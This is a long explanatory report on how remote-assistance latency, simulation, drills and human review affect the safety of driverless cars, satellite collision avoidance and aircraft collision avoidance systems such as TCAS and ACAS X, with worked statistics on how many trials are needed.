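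The network caused little of the remaining delay. On 5G, it took about 10 milliseconds to carry a command and 15 to carry an image, out of an average end-to-end delay of 499 milliseconds. The steering mechanism and its controller took roughly 270 milliseconds, and the camera about 120. The researchers estimated the steering and camera figures by subtracting the delays they could measure from the total. A faster network would barely reduce this car's delay, and a company that reports only its network delay may leave out most of the delay a remote driver experiences.

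The car was parked throughout the 2026 tests because cables connected the gyroscopes to the computers. In the 2025 tests, median latency over 5G was about 163 milliseconds lower at 10 km/h than when parked, which the researchers attribute to lower steering resistance in a moving car. The half-second figure may therefore be too high for a moving car, although a moving car can also enter areas with worse mobile coverage.

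### The slowest few per cent

The two tests at 10 km/h had medians of 768 and 815 milliseconds, a difference of 6%. But 1.4% of the measurements in the first test exceeded one second, compared with 5.4% in the second. A remote driver who makes one steering correction per second makes 600 in ten minutes. About 8 of those corrections would take more than a second to reach the wheel at the first test's rate, and about 32 at the second's.

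A driver can learn to allow for a steady delay by steering slightly early. An occasional long delay is harder to anticipate, and it may come just as a pedestrian steps out. Late commands may also come in groups, for example when the car enters an area with poor coverage. Engineers should therefore record how long each group lasts as well as the overall percentage of late commands.

Provost and colleagues link the difference between the two tests to how they synchronised the clocks. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the clocks never differed by more than 4.5 milliseconds in an hour-long check, and synchronising the measuring devices doesn't affect how fast the car steers. The two drives probably differed in some other way.

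A small test can easily miss rare delays. If 1% of commands are very late, independently of one another, a test of 100 commands has a 37% chance of containing no very late ones. The roughly 100 measurements per network in the 2026 tests are enough to estimate a median but provide little information about the slowest 1%.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a company wants to claim that at least 99% of responses meet the deadline. If the true share were exactly 99%, the probability that n independent trials would all succeed is 0.99ⁿ. The company needs enough trials to make such a lucky run unlikely. For 95% confidence, the probability must be no more than 5%:

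pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

where p is the share of timely responses that the company wants to claim, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| At least 90% respond in time | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 |

Many takeover experiments have about 20 participants. If all 20 respond in time, the result supports a claim of only about 86%.

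A good system can also fail this test. If the true share is 99.5%, the chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure is 22%. Allowing one failure raises the required number of trials to 473, and allowing two raises it to 628. The company has to choose the number of trials and allowed failures before testing. If it repeats a failed test until it gets a perfect run, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

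The calculation also assumes that trials are independent. Thirty workers who each answer ten requests provide 300 trials, but a worker who is slow once may be slow every time. In the extreme case where each worker always succeeds or always fails, the company effectively has 30 independent trials and can claim only about 90%. Each driver can be truly surprised only once, so a test that requires 299 surprise trials needs 299 drivers.

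Finally, the trials must represent real use. If all 299 take place on weekday afternoons, they provide no direct evidence about a tired worker at 4 a.m. A busy operations centre can collect thousands of routine requests across all shifts from its own logs, but it needs drills for situations that the logs rarely contain.

### Testing a remote operations centre

A company could run such drills by adding requests from simulated cars to the real queue. Workers would know that drills happen, but not when. The simulated requests would look like any others, but the answers would go only to a simulator. A supervisor could stop the drill at once, and extra staff would be ready to handle real requests.

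The system should record when each car raises its request, when a worker opens it, when the worker answers, and when the car acts or starts its fallback. The car and the operations centre need synchronised clocks. The company should set a deadline for each type of request before the drill. An answer passes only if it is correct, arrives in time and is still safe when the car acts on it.

| Condition | What the testers do | What they look for |
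|---|---|---|
| Normal load | Add a few requests at random times over several weeks | The share answered correctly and on time, across all shifts |
| Surge | Have hundreds of simulated cars reach dark traffic lights within ten minutes | Whether a car blocking an ambulance gets help before one in a quiet street |
| Degraded network | Delay the video, freeze it for several seconds, then cut the connection | Whether workers notice that the picture is old, and whether the car's fallback starts on time |
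| Shift change | Start a complicated case ten minutes before the handover | Whether the next worker understands the case or has to start again |
| Misleading question | Have a car ask whether a "parked truck" is blocking its lane when the vehicle is really a school bus with its stop arms out | Whether workers report the bus or just answer the question |

The misleading question tests a different skill from the others. The answer "No, the lane is clear" could be quick and literally correct, yet send the car past the bus. Workers need a way to reject the question, such as a button that tells the car to stay where it is. If managers reward only speed, workers may learn not to use it.

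Testers should also combine conditions. A citywide power cut could overload the mobile network and increase the number of requests at the same time, so a centre that passes separate surge and network drills might fail when both problems occur at once.

Requests in a surge drill share the same staff, queue and software, so counting each one as a separate trial overstates the evidence. Three hundred requests in one simulated blackout are closer to one trial than to 300. Five successful drills would support claiming only about a 55% chance that the centre can handle the next one. Surge drills are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for proving that failures are rare.

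### A late warning at night

A satellite operator could run a similar drill by sending its on-call team a simulated conjunction warning at 03:00, with the closest approach at 08:00. If the satellite has to start its burn at 07:15 and the last ground station pass before then is at 06:30, the team has three and a half hours to prepare its commands. The drill should start with an automated alert to the on-call phone, because a test that begins with everyone at their desks would miss the kind of paging fault that affected SpaceX in the Aeolus case.

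The testers would record when someone acknowledges the alert, logs in, receives screening results, makes a decision and has the commands ready. They would block the commands from reaching the satellite and have a colleague play the other operator, so that nobody outside the company mistakes the drill for a real warning. They would also check whether the planned path avoids other objects.

In one version of the drill, the first person on call doesn't answer. In another, new tracking data at 05:30 show that the risk has almost disappeared, and the team has to decide whether to cancel the burn. Twelve successful monthly drills would support a claim that the team can meet the deadline only about 78% of the time. The times for each step may be more useful, because they could show, for example, that the team spent 40 minutes trying to reach someone who could approve the burn.

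## How are these systems tested across varied conditions?

Monthly drills show how an on-call team handles warnings, but satellites and driverless cars meet far more situations than their operators can rehearse. Engineers therefore run most tests in simulation, where they can repeat an encounter with a wetter road, a slower network or an operator who never answers. They then check some of the results on test tracks, public roads or real spacecraft computers. This approach is good for finding faults, but it is weaker evidence that a rare failure won't happen, because the simulation may misrepresent how people behave or leave out the condition that causes it.

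### From a list of conditions to a set of tests

Scenario-based testing starts from the operational design domain, the stated conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which a vehicle's makers intend its automation to work. Engineers list the situations that could arise there, decide what to vary and over what range, and simulate the results. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo used the method in preparing its driverless services in San Francisco and Phoenix:

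1. Combine types of road user, positions, traffic controls and manoeuvres into a list of possible conflicts. Drop any that the domain excludes or that could never lead to a collision.
2. Compare the list with crash records and with video of real crashes and near-crashes, and add what is missing. These sources also supply realistic speeds and accelerations.
3. Add features that could make a conflict harder to handle, such as a low sun, a steep slope or an object that hides a pedestrian.
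4. Build simulations, mostly from sensor data recorded on a test track.
5. Run each new version of the driving software through the simulations, and check on the track that the simulator predicts the right outcomes.

Test drivers can keep a safe distance on the track because engineers can later change the recorded positions or speeds to create a near-collision. Mannequins replace pedestrians in the more dangerous tests. If a scenario is too fast for the track, or needs something the track lacks, such as a tram, Waymo generates the sensor data artificially.

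The method covers only conflicts that other road users start, and Waymo tests sensor failures separately. It also leaves out the risk that another driver hits the car after it swerves or stops to avoid a collision, which is one of the main dangers of a fallback that stops in the lane. Because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, the results can't give a crash rate.

UN Regulation 157 leaves more of these choices to the testers. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which draws test scenarios from recorded motorway traffic, explains that the regulation describes its tests in general terms, such as another vehicle cutting in. The technical service assessing the car selects the exact parameters.

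### Adding the person to the test

Waymo's method tests the car alone, since a Level 4 car has to avoid collisions without immediate human help. To find out what a remote worker's delay does, a company has to make the worker's answer another variable. Suppose a driverless car has stopped behind a broken-down lorry and asks whether it may pass by using the oncoming lane. A test plan might include these values:

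| Variable | Five levels |
|---|---|
| Speed of oncoming traffic | 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 km/h |
| Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog or low sun |
| Gap between oncoming vehicles | 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 s |
| Network delay, one way | 50, 150, 300 or 500 ms, or no connection |
| Worker's answer | Correct after 3, 15 or 60 s, wrong after 3 s, or none |

Five variables with five levels each give 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. At two minutes per run, one computer working in real time would finish in just over four days, and 100 computers in about an hour. A test track that needed 15 minutes per run would take about 98 eight-hour days. A sixth variable raises the total to 15,625, and ten variables give nearly 10 million. Engineers call this growth "parameter explosion".

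Tests need a separate pass criterion for each kind of human response. If the answer is wrong, the car should reject it. If no answer comes, the car should start its fallback on time and block the road no longer than necessary. Some failures appear only when variables interact. For example, a worker might correctly say that the car can use a ten-second gap but take 15 seconds to answer, by which time the gap has closed.

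### Fewer combinations

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of runs by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination. In the lorry example, one run must include fog with a 60-second answer, and another must include fog with no answer. There are 250 such pairs and each run covers ten, so at least 25 runs are necessary, and 25 are enough.

Each variable has five levels, numbered from 0 to 4. The set includes all 25 combinations of the first two variables, *a* and *b*. The levels of the other three are the remainders when *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b* and *a* + 3*b* are divided by 5. For any two variables, every pair of levels then occurs exactly once.

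These 25 runs will catch any failure that depends on just two of the levels. They are much less likely to catch a failure that depends on three, such as heavy rain, a seven-second gap and a 15-second answer, because they include only 20% of the possible triples. Covering every triple takes 125 runs, which is only 4% of the full set.

Tests can also miss failures that occur only between the chosen levels. If the car fails only when an answer takes 8 to 12 seconds, tests at 3, 15 and 60 seconds will miss the failure. Engineers can add runs wherever the result changes from pass to fail. Combinatorial testing still doesn't measure how often the failure would occur on the road, because it weights common and rare combinations equally.

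### Estimating a one-in-a-million risk

To estimate how often a failure occurs, engineers can draw the conditions at random, in the proportions expected on real roads, and count the failures. This is called Monte Carlo simulation. If a failure has probability *p* and there are *N* independent runs, the relative error of the estimate is roughly

relative error ≈ 1 / √(p × N)

Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs, which would produce around 100 failures. About a third of such estimates would still be more than 10% off. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) shows that the required number of runs grows without limit as the failure gets rarer.

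Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) sets out the calculation:

estimated probability = (1/N) × sum over the failures of (real probability of the conditions / simulated probability of the conditions)

The estimate is right on average, provided that the simulation gives every condition that could cause a failure some chance of appearing.

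In the earlier illustrative distribution, about 0.3% of drivers took longer than ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. If engineers make 30% of the simulated drivers this slow, slow drivers are 100 times too common, so each of their collisions counts as one hundredth of a collision. In 10,000 runs, 3,000 drivers are slow. If 60 of them crash and nobody else does, the estimate is 60 × 0.01 / 10,000, or 6 collisions per 100,000 requests. Plain simulation would need about a million runs to match that precision.

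Reducing the number of simulation runs this way depends on correctly guessing which drivers are most likely to crash. Drivers who respond faster are underrepresented in the simulation, so each of their collisions would count as about 1.4 collisions. If one of them had crashed, the estimate would have more than tripled, to about 20 per 100,000.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used an adaptive form of importance sampling, which adjusts the simulated conditions as results come in. It tested a complete driving system, including its machine-learning perception software, in a motorway scenario. The method was 2 to 20 times faster than plain random simulation. If a 20-fold speedup carried over to the one-in-a-million failure, 100 million runs would fall to 5 million. The gain is smaller than in the invented example,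 perhaps because real crashes seldom depend on a single variable that engineers can identify beforehand.

### Standing in for a human driver

A simulation that includes people needs a rule for when they respond. A fixed delay is the simplest rule, but it removes the slow responses that cause many of the failures. Drawing each delay from measured response times keeps those slow responses, as long as the data include people who never responded. Some models instead calculate the delay from what the person could see. Engineers also use simulated drivers to set a standard that the automation should match.

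The guidance in UN Regulation 157 includes a model of a careful driver with fixed timings. When a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The model separates preventable collisions, which the automation should avoid, from those that even a careful driver could not prevent.

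Suppose the other car cuts in at a constant speed, travelling 10 m/s slower. The careful driver needs a gap of about 21 m to avoid hitting it, and uses 11.5 m of that before the brakes act. The automation should therefore avoid the collision if the gap is 25 m when the risk becomes apparent, but under the model, braking can't prevent a collision at 18 m.

Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Its response time isn't fixed. According to Kusano and colleagues, it depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds:

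response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end. With an invented intercept of 0.5 seconds and a slope of 0.7, NIEON would respond in 0.78 seconds to a car that shoots out within 0.4 seconds, and in 1.9 seconds to one that drifts across over two seconds. This approach addresses a problem described in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), that real traffic conflicts often have no clear moment from which to measure response time.

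Waymo uses NIEON to judge whether its software is ready for driverless operation. Within each group of scenarios, the software has to cause no more collisions and no more serious injury events than NIEON would. Waymo chose a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter because NIEON responds faster.

NIEON is a demanding standard in some respects. It models a driver who never looks away, and Waymo simulates that driver braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best of the three outcomes. A real driver has to choose one without knowing how the others would turn out. But changing the intercept can make the standard easier or harder, so a claim that a car "beats NIEON" means little without the settings.

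*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with NIEON in simulations of 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and removed 93% of the serious injury risk, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%. A difference of two collisions in 16 is small. The comparison also may not describe Waymo's current software, because Kusano and colleagues had already cited the 84% figure in 2022. The results are more informative about NIEON, which would have prevented most of these collisions even though a human driver had not.

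Waymo also uses response time to check its tests. A scenario that NIEON always passes, or can never pass, does little to show whether the software is better or worse. Engineers vary NIEON's response time in fixed steps and see whether its failure rate changes. If it doesn't, they collect more scenarios of that kind. A company could check its remote assistance tests the same way, by varying the worker's delay until the results change.

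Both reference drivers are attentive from the start, so neither should represent someone who has been watching a video when a takeover request sounds. They would make the takeover look much too easy.

Newer models are meant to represent how a person decides. In an evidence accumulation model, each moment of observation adds noisy evidence that action is needed, and the simulated person acts when the total reaches a threshold. Weak or confusing evidence takes longer to add up, which produces the long tail of slow responses seen in experiments. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews the use of such models for human behaviour in traffic.

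According to Waymo (2026), NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, whereas the company's latest model, the Reference Driver (ReD), also simulates how the driver's beliefs change and which manoeuvre the driver selects. ReD can slow down before a conflict develops. It needs no human annotation, so it could assess thousands of scenarios automatically.

The measure of a careful driver therefore comes largely from Waymo, whose own cars are judged against it. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents the underlying research, states that four of its authors worked for Waymo and that the company partly funded the work at Delft University of Technology. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can check the model. A regulator would still have to decide how good a driver the model should represent.

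### What aviation learned about pilot delay

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its instructions usually come about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, so TCAS has to allow for the time pilots take to respond.

According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), TCAS predicts what would happen if the pilot waited five seconds and then climbed or descended, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then chooses the gentlest instruction that still gives enough separation, again assuming a five-second delay. In earlier simulations, TCAS cut the estimated risk of collision about eightfold when one aircraft had it, and about 62-fold when both had it and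 both crews followed its instructions.

Crews don't always follow TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted TCAS. A faster response would not have helped, because they were responding to the wrong instruction. Procedures now give TCAS priority over the controller.

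ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), the successor to TCAS II, allows for a range of pilot delays rather than a single delay. In the calculation behind its instructions, a pilot who has not yet responded has a fixed chance of responding at each time step. If that chance were one in five every second, the average delay would be five seconds, but about 11% of pilots would still not have responded after ten. Accounting for these slower pilots can favor giving an instruction earlier or choosing one that still works if the response is late.

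To test ACAS X on realistic encounters, researchers extracted examples of aircraft flying near each other from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They used these examples to build a statistical model with two parts, one for the aircraft's starting positions and speeds and one for how these change from moment to moment. The model preserves relationships between variables, such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. Researchers can generate as many new encounters from it as they need.

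*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) lists results for several sets of simulated encounters. The measure was the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These events were 17% less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS in a set of about 75 million encounters, and 54% less likely in another set of 100,000. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the choice of encounters.

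According to Katz and colleagues, the developers checked their simulations by flying 279 scripted encounters, which helped them correct the simulation tools and revealed several performance problems. Airline pilots then used the system in ordinary flights across the United States for nine months. That evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft. Neither test involved enough flying to measure a rare collision risk directly.

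### Searching for the most likely failure

Simulating millions of random encounters can show how often a good system fails, but it is a slow way to find out why. Adaptive stress testing looks for failures with a learning algorithm that controls the random parts of the simulation, such as how each pilot flies before responding to an instruction. The algorithm receives a large reward for causing a near-collision and a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft miss. It also scores better for behaviour that is likely under the statistical model, because otherwise it might make a pilot dive into another aircraft.

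Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X. Their simulated pilots always followed instructions correctly, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while plain random simulation found none with the same computing time. Because the encounters started from dangerous positions and the algorithm deliberately searched for failures, the 18% is not a failure rate for ACAS X.

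Several of the failures came from the delay itself. In one, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb while their aircraft was above the other. During the five seconds before the pilot responded, the two aircraft crossed in height, so the pilot began climbing from below, towards the other aircraft. ACAS X then reversed its instruction, but the pilot needed another three seconds to respond, and by then it was too late. Both instructions made sense when ACAS X gave them but were out of date by the time the pilot responded.

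The researchers also searched for encounters in which only one system failed, and found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X and 39 with TCAS. ACAS X tends to give instructions later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves pilots less time if both aircraft are climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions just as the aircraft crossed, and the delay then made them cross again, much as delay makes the remotely driven car weave from side to side.

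Many of these failures required very unusual flying, such as a hard turn during a rapid descent. The simulation also left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before any instruction, and its sensors had no noise. More importantly for human delay, no simulated pilot ignored an instruction or kept doing the opposite. A remote assistance test using the method could also let the algorithm choose the worker's delay and answer, with a penalty for unlikely choices.

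### Replaying old satellite warnings

Satellite operators can test new software on past conjunctions. The test feeds archived conjunction messages to the software in their original order, so it has only the data an operator would have had at each point. Testers can delay the operator's decision by ten minutes or six hours, replace it with a wrong one, or leave it out.

Replay becomes unreliable if the software decides to move the satellite, because all the later messages in the archive describe a path that the satellite would no longer follow. If the real operator moved the satellite at the time, the recorded risk falls after the manoeuvre, so software that did nothing would look as if it had made a good decision. High-risk cases are also scarce, making up only about 3% of the historical conjunctions that Ferrara and colleagues used.

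In synthetic encounters, engineers choose the true paths of both objects, including some that collide, and generate imperfect tracking data from them. They know the correct decision in every case and can simulate what happens after a manoeuvre. But synthetic data may be unrealistically easy to handle. The policy that Ferrara and colleagues trained saved propellant overall on synthetic conjunctions but not on historical ones.

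The tests should include tracking data whose stated accuracy is wrong. In the earlier example with a predicted miss of 200 m, if a message gave the position uncertainty as 50 m when it was actually 100 m, the calculated probability of collision would be about 100 times too low. The software would probably dismiss a conjunction that warranted a manoeuvre.

Testers can also remove ground station passes from the simulation. Suppose a satellite has three passes left before its burn, and each has a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three passes fail in about one in 8,000 cases. If a fault at the only ground station causes most of the failures, all three could fail in close to one in 20. The simulation therefore needs to include station outages as well as single missed passes.

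Software that works on an office computer may fail on a spacecraft's slower processor. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real flight computer to a simulator that supplies artificial sensor data and receives the thruster commands. They can interrupt an upload, restart the computer just before a burn, or send a cancellation while it is calculating. These tests run in real time, so a day-long sequence takes a day to test. Testing all 3,125 combinations of five variables would take one test rig eight and a half years, while the 25 runs that cover every pair would take less than a month.

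### How many miles would prove it?

Testing on real roads avoids the errors of simulation, but serious crashes are rare. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The formula is the same as the one for takeover trials, with miles in place of trials:

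n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

To support the claim with 95% confidence, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to do this. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

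Fleets have grown since then. At the same speed and hours, the 3,000 cars that Waymo had in February 2026 would cover 275 million miles in about five months, so driving that distance is now feasible. But Kalra and Paddock were asking whether test drives could prove safety before the cars carried passengers, and most of these miles would come afterward.

Other problems remain however many miles the cars drive. The software may change several times while the miles accumulate, and it is a matter of judgement how far results from the earlier miles apply to the latest version. The national death rate covers motorways, country roads and drunk drivers, so it isn't a fair comparison for cars that drive only in certain cities.

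### When the simulation is wrong

A hundred million simulated runs can reduce the random error to 10%, but they do not correct mistakes in the simulation itself. If engineers draw response times from a bell curve that leaves out most of the slowest drivers, as in the first section's example, extra runs will not reveal the error because every run uses the same wrong curve.

Engineers can look for such errors by comparing simulations with real tests. Kusano and colleagues describe checking whether Waymo's simulator gives the same outcomes as track tests. If the two agree in 300 comparisons, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the simulator is right about 99% of the time in similar cases. This is useful for finding faults, but it is far too weak to confirm a one-in-a-million failure rate. The fastest and most dangerous scenarios are also the hardest to check on a track, so Waymo simulates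 them with artificial sensor data.

Simulating one car at a time can also miss failures that many cars share. Each car might pass a test at a dark traffic light when a worker answers in five seconds, yet many cars asking at once could overwhelm the workers, as happened in San Francisco. To catch this, a simulation has to include the whole fleet, the queue and a limited number of workers. It also has to let power cuts, network faults and slow answers occur together. If each affects 1% of requests independently, all three coincide in one request in a million, but if a power cut usually brings the other two, they coincide in nearly one in a hundred.

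Formal verification offers stronger evidence by proving that a mathematical model of the system obeys a rule in every situation the model can represent. For example, Katz and colleagues describe checking that a neural network that generates ACAS X instructions for pilots never generates one to descend towards an aircraft directly below when both are flying level. The proof covers cases that random tests could miss, but it applies to the real system only if the model's assumptions are true. Engineers often have to simplify the model when the system is complicated, and a proof about the instructions can't guarantee that a pilot will follow them.

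Some dangers fall outside what a system is designed to handle. In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to extend collision avoidance to helicopters with a new version of ACAS X. Testing TCAS further against its existing requirements would not have addressed this danger.

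Aviation continues to collect evidence after a system enters service. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an instruction to climb or descend, it broadcasts a report that researchers and regulators can record. They compare these reports with the tracks of nearby aircraft to see where the instructions cause problems. The developers of ACAS X used such records to reduce unwanted alerts. An equivalent record for driverless cars would need to include every request for help, how long the answer took, what the car did meanwhile, and whether the answer was still right when the car acted on it.

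## When is human review worth the delay, and when is testing the better safeguard?

A human reviewer can catch errors as they happen, including ones nobody foresaw, but only while there is still time to act. Testing has no such deadline, and engineers can repeat a test thousands of times, but they can test only the situations they think of. To decide whether human review makes its machines safer, a company needs to know how often its remote workers answer late and how often they are wrong. It could learn both by recording every request, answer and delay.

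### A simple model of review

Suppose a machine proposes an action and a person has to approve it before a deadline. Four probabilities matter:

- *p*: the machine's action is wrong
- *h*: the reviewer catches an error when there is one
- *e*: the reviewer wrongly blocks a correct action
- *q*: the answer comes too late

If all failures are equally bad and a late answer always causes harm, the failure rates are

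without review: p

with review: q + (1 − q) × [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)e]

The first *q* covers late answers. The bracketed part covers answers that arrive in time but are wrong, because the reviewer either misses an error or blocks a correct action.

Suppose the machine is wrong 1% of the time, and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors and never blocks a correct action. In 10,000 decisions, the machine alone would fail 100 times. A reviewer who was never late would cut this to 20. If each late answer counts as a failure, review helps only when fewer than about 80 answers are late, so *q* must be below about 0.8%.

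That standard is hard to meet. In the illustrative distribution from the first section, about 2% of people needed more than seven seconds to respond and about 0.3% needed more than ten. Reviewers like these would raise the number of failures from 100 to about 220 with a seven-second deadline, but cut it to about 50 with a ten-second deadline.

Mistaken objections further lower the acceptable share of late answers. If the reviewer also blocks 0.5% of correct actions, review helps only if fewer than 0.3% of answers are late. If the reviewer blocks more than about 0.8% of correct actions, review doesn't help even when every answer is on time.

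Review also becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. If the machine is wrong only 0.1% of the time, late answers have to stay below 0.08%. The reviewer would probably catch a smaller share of the errors too, because a person who sees one error in a thousand requests has much the same problem as Mackworth's participants watching their dial.

Testing lowers *p*. If engineers find and fix four-fifths of the machine's errors before release, its failure rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, the same rate as with a reviewer who is never late. By the formula for takeover trials, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.2% takes 1,497 representative trials without a failure. Engineers can easily run that many simulations of emergency braking. Testing whether a car understands a police officer's hand signals is much harder, because nobody can list all the ways officers give them.

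Late answers often come in bursts, but the model treats them as evenly spread. Suppose 1% of requests arrive during surges, when half of the answers are late, and only 0.1% of answers are late the rest of the time. Overall, 0.6% of answers are late, so review looks worthwhile on average. During a surge, however, review raises the failure rate from 1% to 50%. The company should keep the reviewers for ordinary days and have another plan for surges.

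### What a good fallback changes

So far the model has assumed that every late answer causes harm. With a fallback, only some of them do. If *f* is the chance that the fallback itself ends in harm, the first term becomes *q* × *f*. The limits for the same machine and reviewer are then:

| Chance that the fallback ends in harm | Review helps if the share of late answers is below |
|---|---|
| 100% (no fallback) | 0.8% |
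| 20% | 4% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 100% |

In the last row, the fallback is as safe as the machine's own action, so a late answer is no worse than having no review. This may be true of a car that can wait at the kerb. But a fallback can become riskier as more machines use it, as happened in the San Francisco blackout.

Some failures are also usually worse than others. If wrongly passing a school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting behind it too long, the same reviewer is worth having even when almost every answer is late. For emergency braking, a late answer is the worse failure because it causes the collision that braking was meant to prevent.

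### Reviewing rules instead of actions

When people can't approve every action in time, they can review the machine's behaviour before or after it acts. They can set the thresholds at which it acts, as SpaceX's staff do for Starlink. They can decide whether a new software release is ready for the fleet, or audit what the machines have done and withdraw them from situations they handle badly. These reviews can take days or weeks without delaying any action.

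A mistake at this level affects many more decisions, though. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each car faces the same kind of decision ten times a day. If a faulty release gets 1% of these decisions wrong and the company takes two weeks to notice, the cars will make 4,200 wrong decisions. Installing the release on only 30 cars for those two weeks would cut the number to 42.

Waymo's difficulties with school buses show how hard it can be to confirm that a release has fixed a problem. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor emeritus who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, writes that the company seems to have had two failed fixes. He roughly estimates that Waymo's record of school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He asks whether the fault had been there all along or was new in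 autumn 2025. If it was new, the cars' earlier safe miles were weak evidence of how the later software would behave around school buses. A company can reduce this risk by repeating its school bus tests on every release, including releases meant to change something else.

The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests that such decisions should be more transparent and involve people outside the company. He also proposes a system like the points system for human drivers, in which repeated violations would force a company to suspend its cars or keep them away from the situation they handle badly. If the criteria were set in advance, nobody would have to argue about the threshold while the violations continued.

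A commenter on the post objected that a car might be worse in a few rare situations but still prevent many deaths overall. That is a good argument against banning such cars altogether, but a weaker one against suspending them for a few hours each school day, because that would keep most of the benefit.

### Four decisions compared

The choice between human review and testing depends on how much time there is, whether the action is reversible, how well engineers can test it, and whether a person has information the machine lacks.

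| Decision | Time available | Can it be undone? | Can engineers test it? | What might a person know that the machine doesn't? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | A second or two | Partly, by releasing the brakes | Yes, in thousands of repeatable scenarios | Very little |
| Passing a blocked lane from a standstill | Often minutes | Yes, until the car pulls out | The driving, but not every reason for the blockage | Whether the road is closed, or what a firefighter wants |
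| Satellite manoeuvre due in two days | About a day before preparation must start | Yes, until shortly before the burn | Mostly, with past and synthetic conjunctions | Whether the other operator has agreed to move |
| Satellite manoeuvre due in two hours | Until the last ground station pass before the burn | Only until that pass | Mostly, in the same way | The same, if the other operator answers |

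Emergency braking should be automatic. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 14 m to stop at 7 m/s². If a remote worker had to approve the braking, with 0.3 seconds for the signals and 1.5 seconds to react, the car would need about 39 m. Unnecessary braking is dangerous because the driver behind may not stop in time, but engineers can measure how often it happens before release and decide whether the rate is acceptable.

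Passing a blocked lane is a better case for human advice, because a stationary car can usually wait. It helps to have the worker decide whether the car should go round, perhaps after speaking to the fire service, and the car decide when the gap in the traffic is large enough. The worker's decision rarely goes out of date within a few seconds, and engineers can test the car's thoroughly.

**A satellite manoeuvre due in two days** leaves time for human approval. Preparation took about a day in the Friday example, so the team can wait for roughly three more tracking updates before starting. A person may also know that the other operator has promised to move, which doesn't appear in the tracking data. Human approval works for an operator with a handful of satellites, but not for a fleet the size of Starlink's.

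A team may have much less than two hours to decide on a manoeuvre due in two hours, because it has to send the command during the last ground station pass before the burn. For a dangerous encounter, preparing a manoeuvre that goes ahead unless someone vetoes it is usually safer than waiting for approval.

Time should come first among these criteria, because the others don't matter if nobody can answer before the deadline. When there is enough time, the best reason to ask a person is that they have knowledge the machine lacks. A worker who looks at the same camera images as the software can offer only a second opinion, and in the Austin school bus case that opinion was wrong.

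### The case for human review

The strongest argument for human review is that tests leave out some situations. Koopman points out that a stop sign on a school bus or in a crossing guard's hand means something different from one on a post. He expects software that learns to drive entirely from examples to struggle with uncommon situations that have their own rules. A person who has never seen a certain kind of road closure can often work out what it means.

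But a worker can help only if the car requests it. If the car confidently mistakes a flooded road for a wet one, no worker will see the problem. In the model's terms, *h* is zero for these errors, however capable the worker is. Human review can therefore help with unfamiliar situations only when the car recognises them as unfamiliar. Engineers can test this by including strange scenes in their simulations and counting how often the car requests help.

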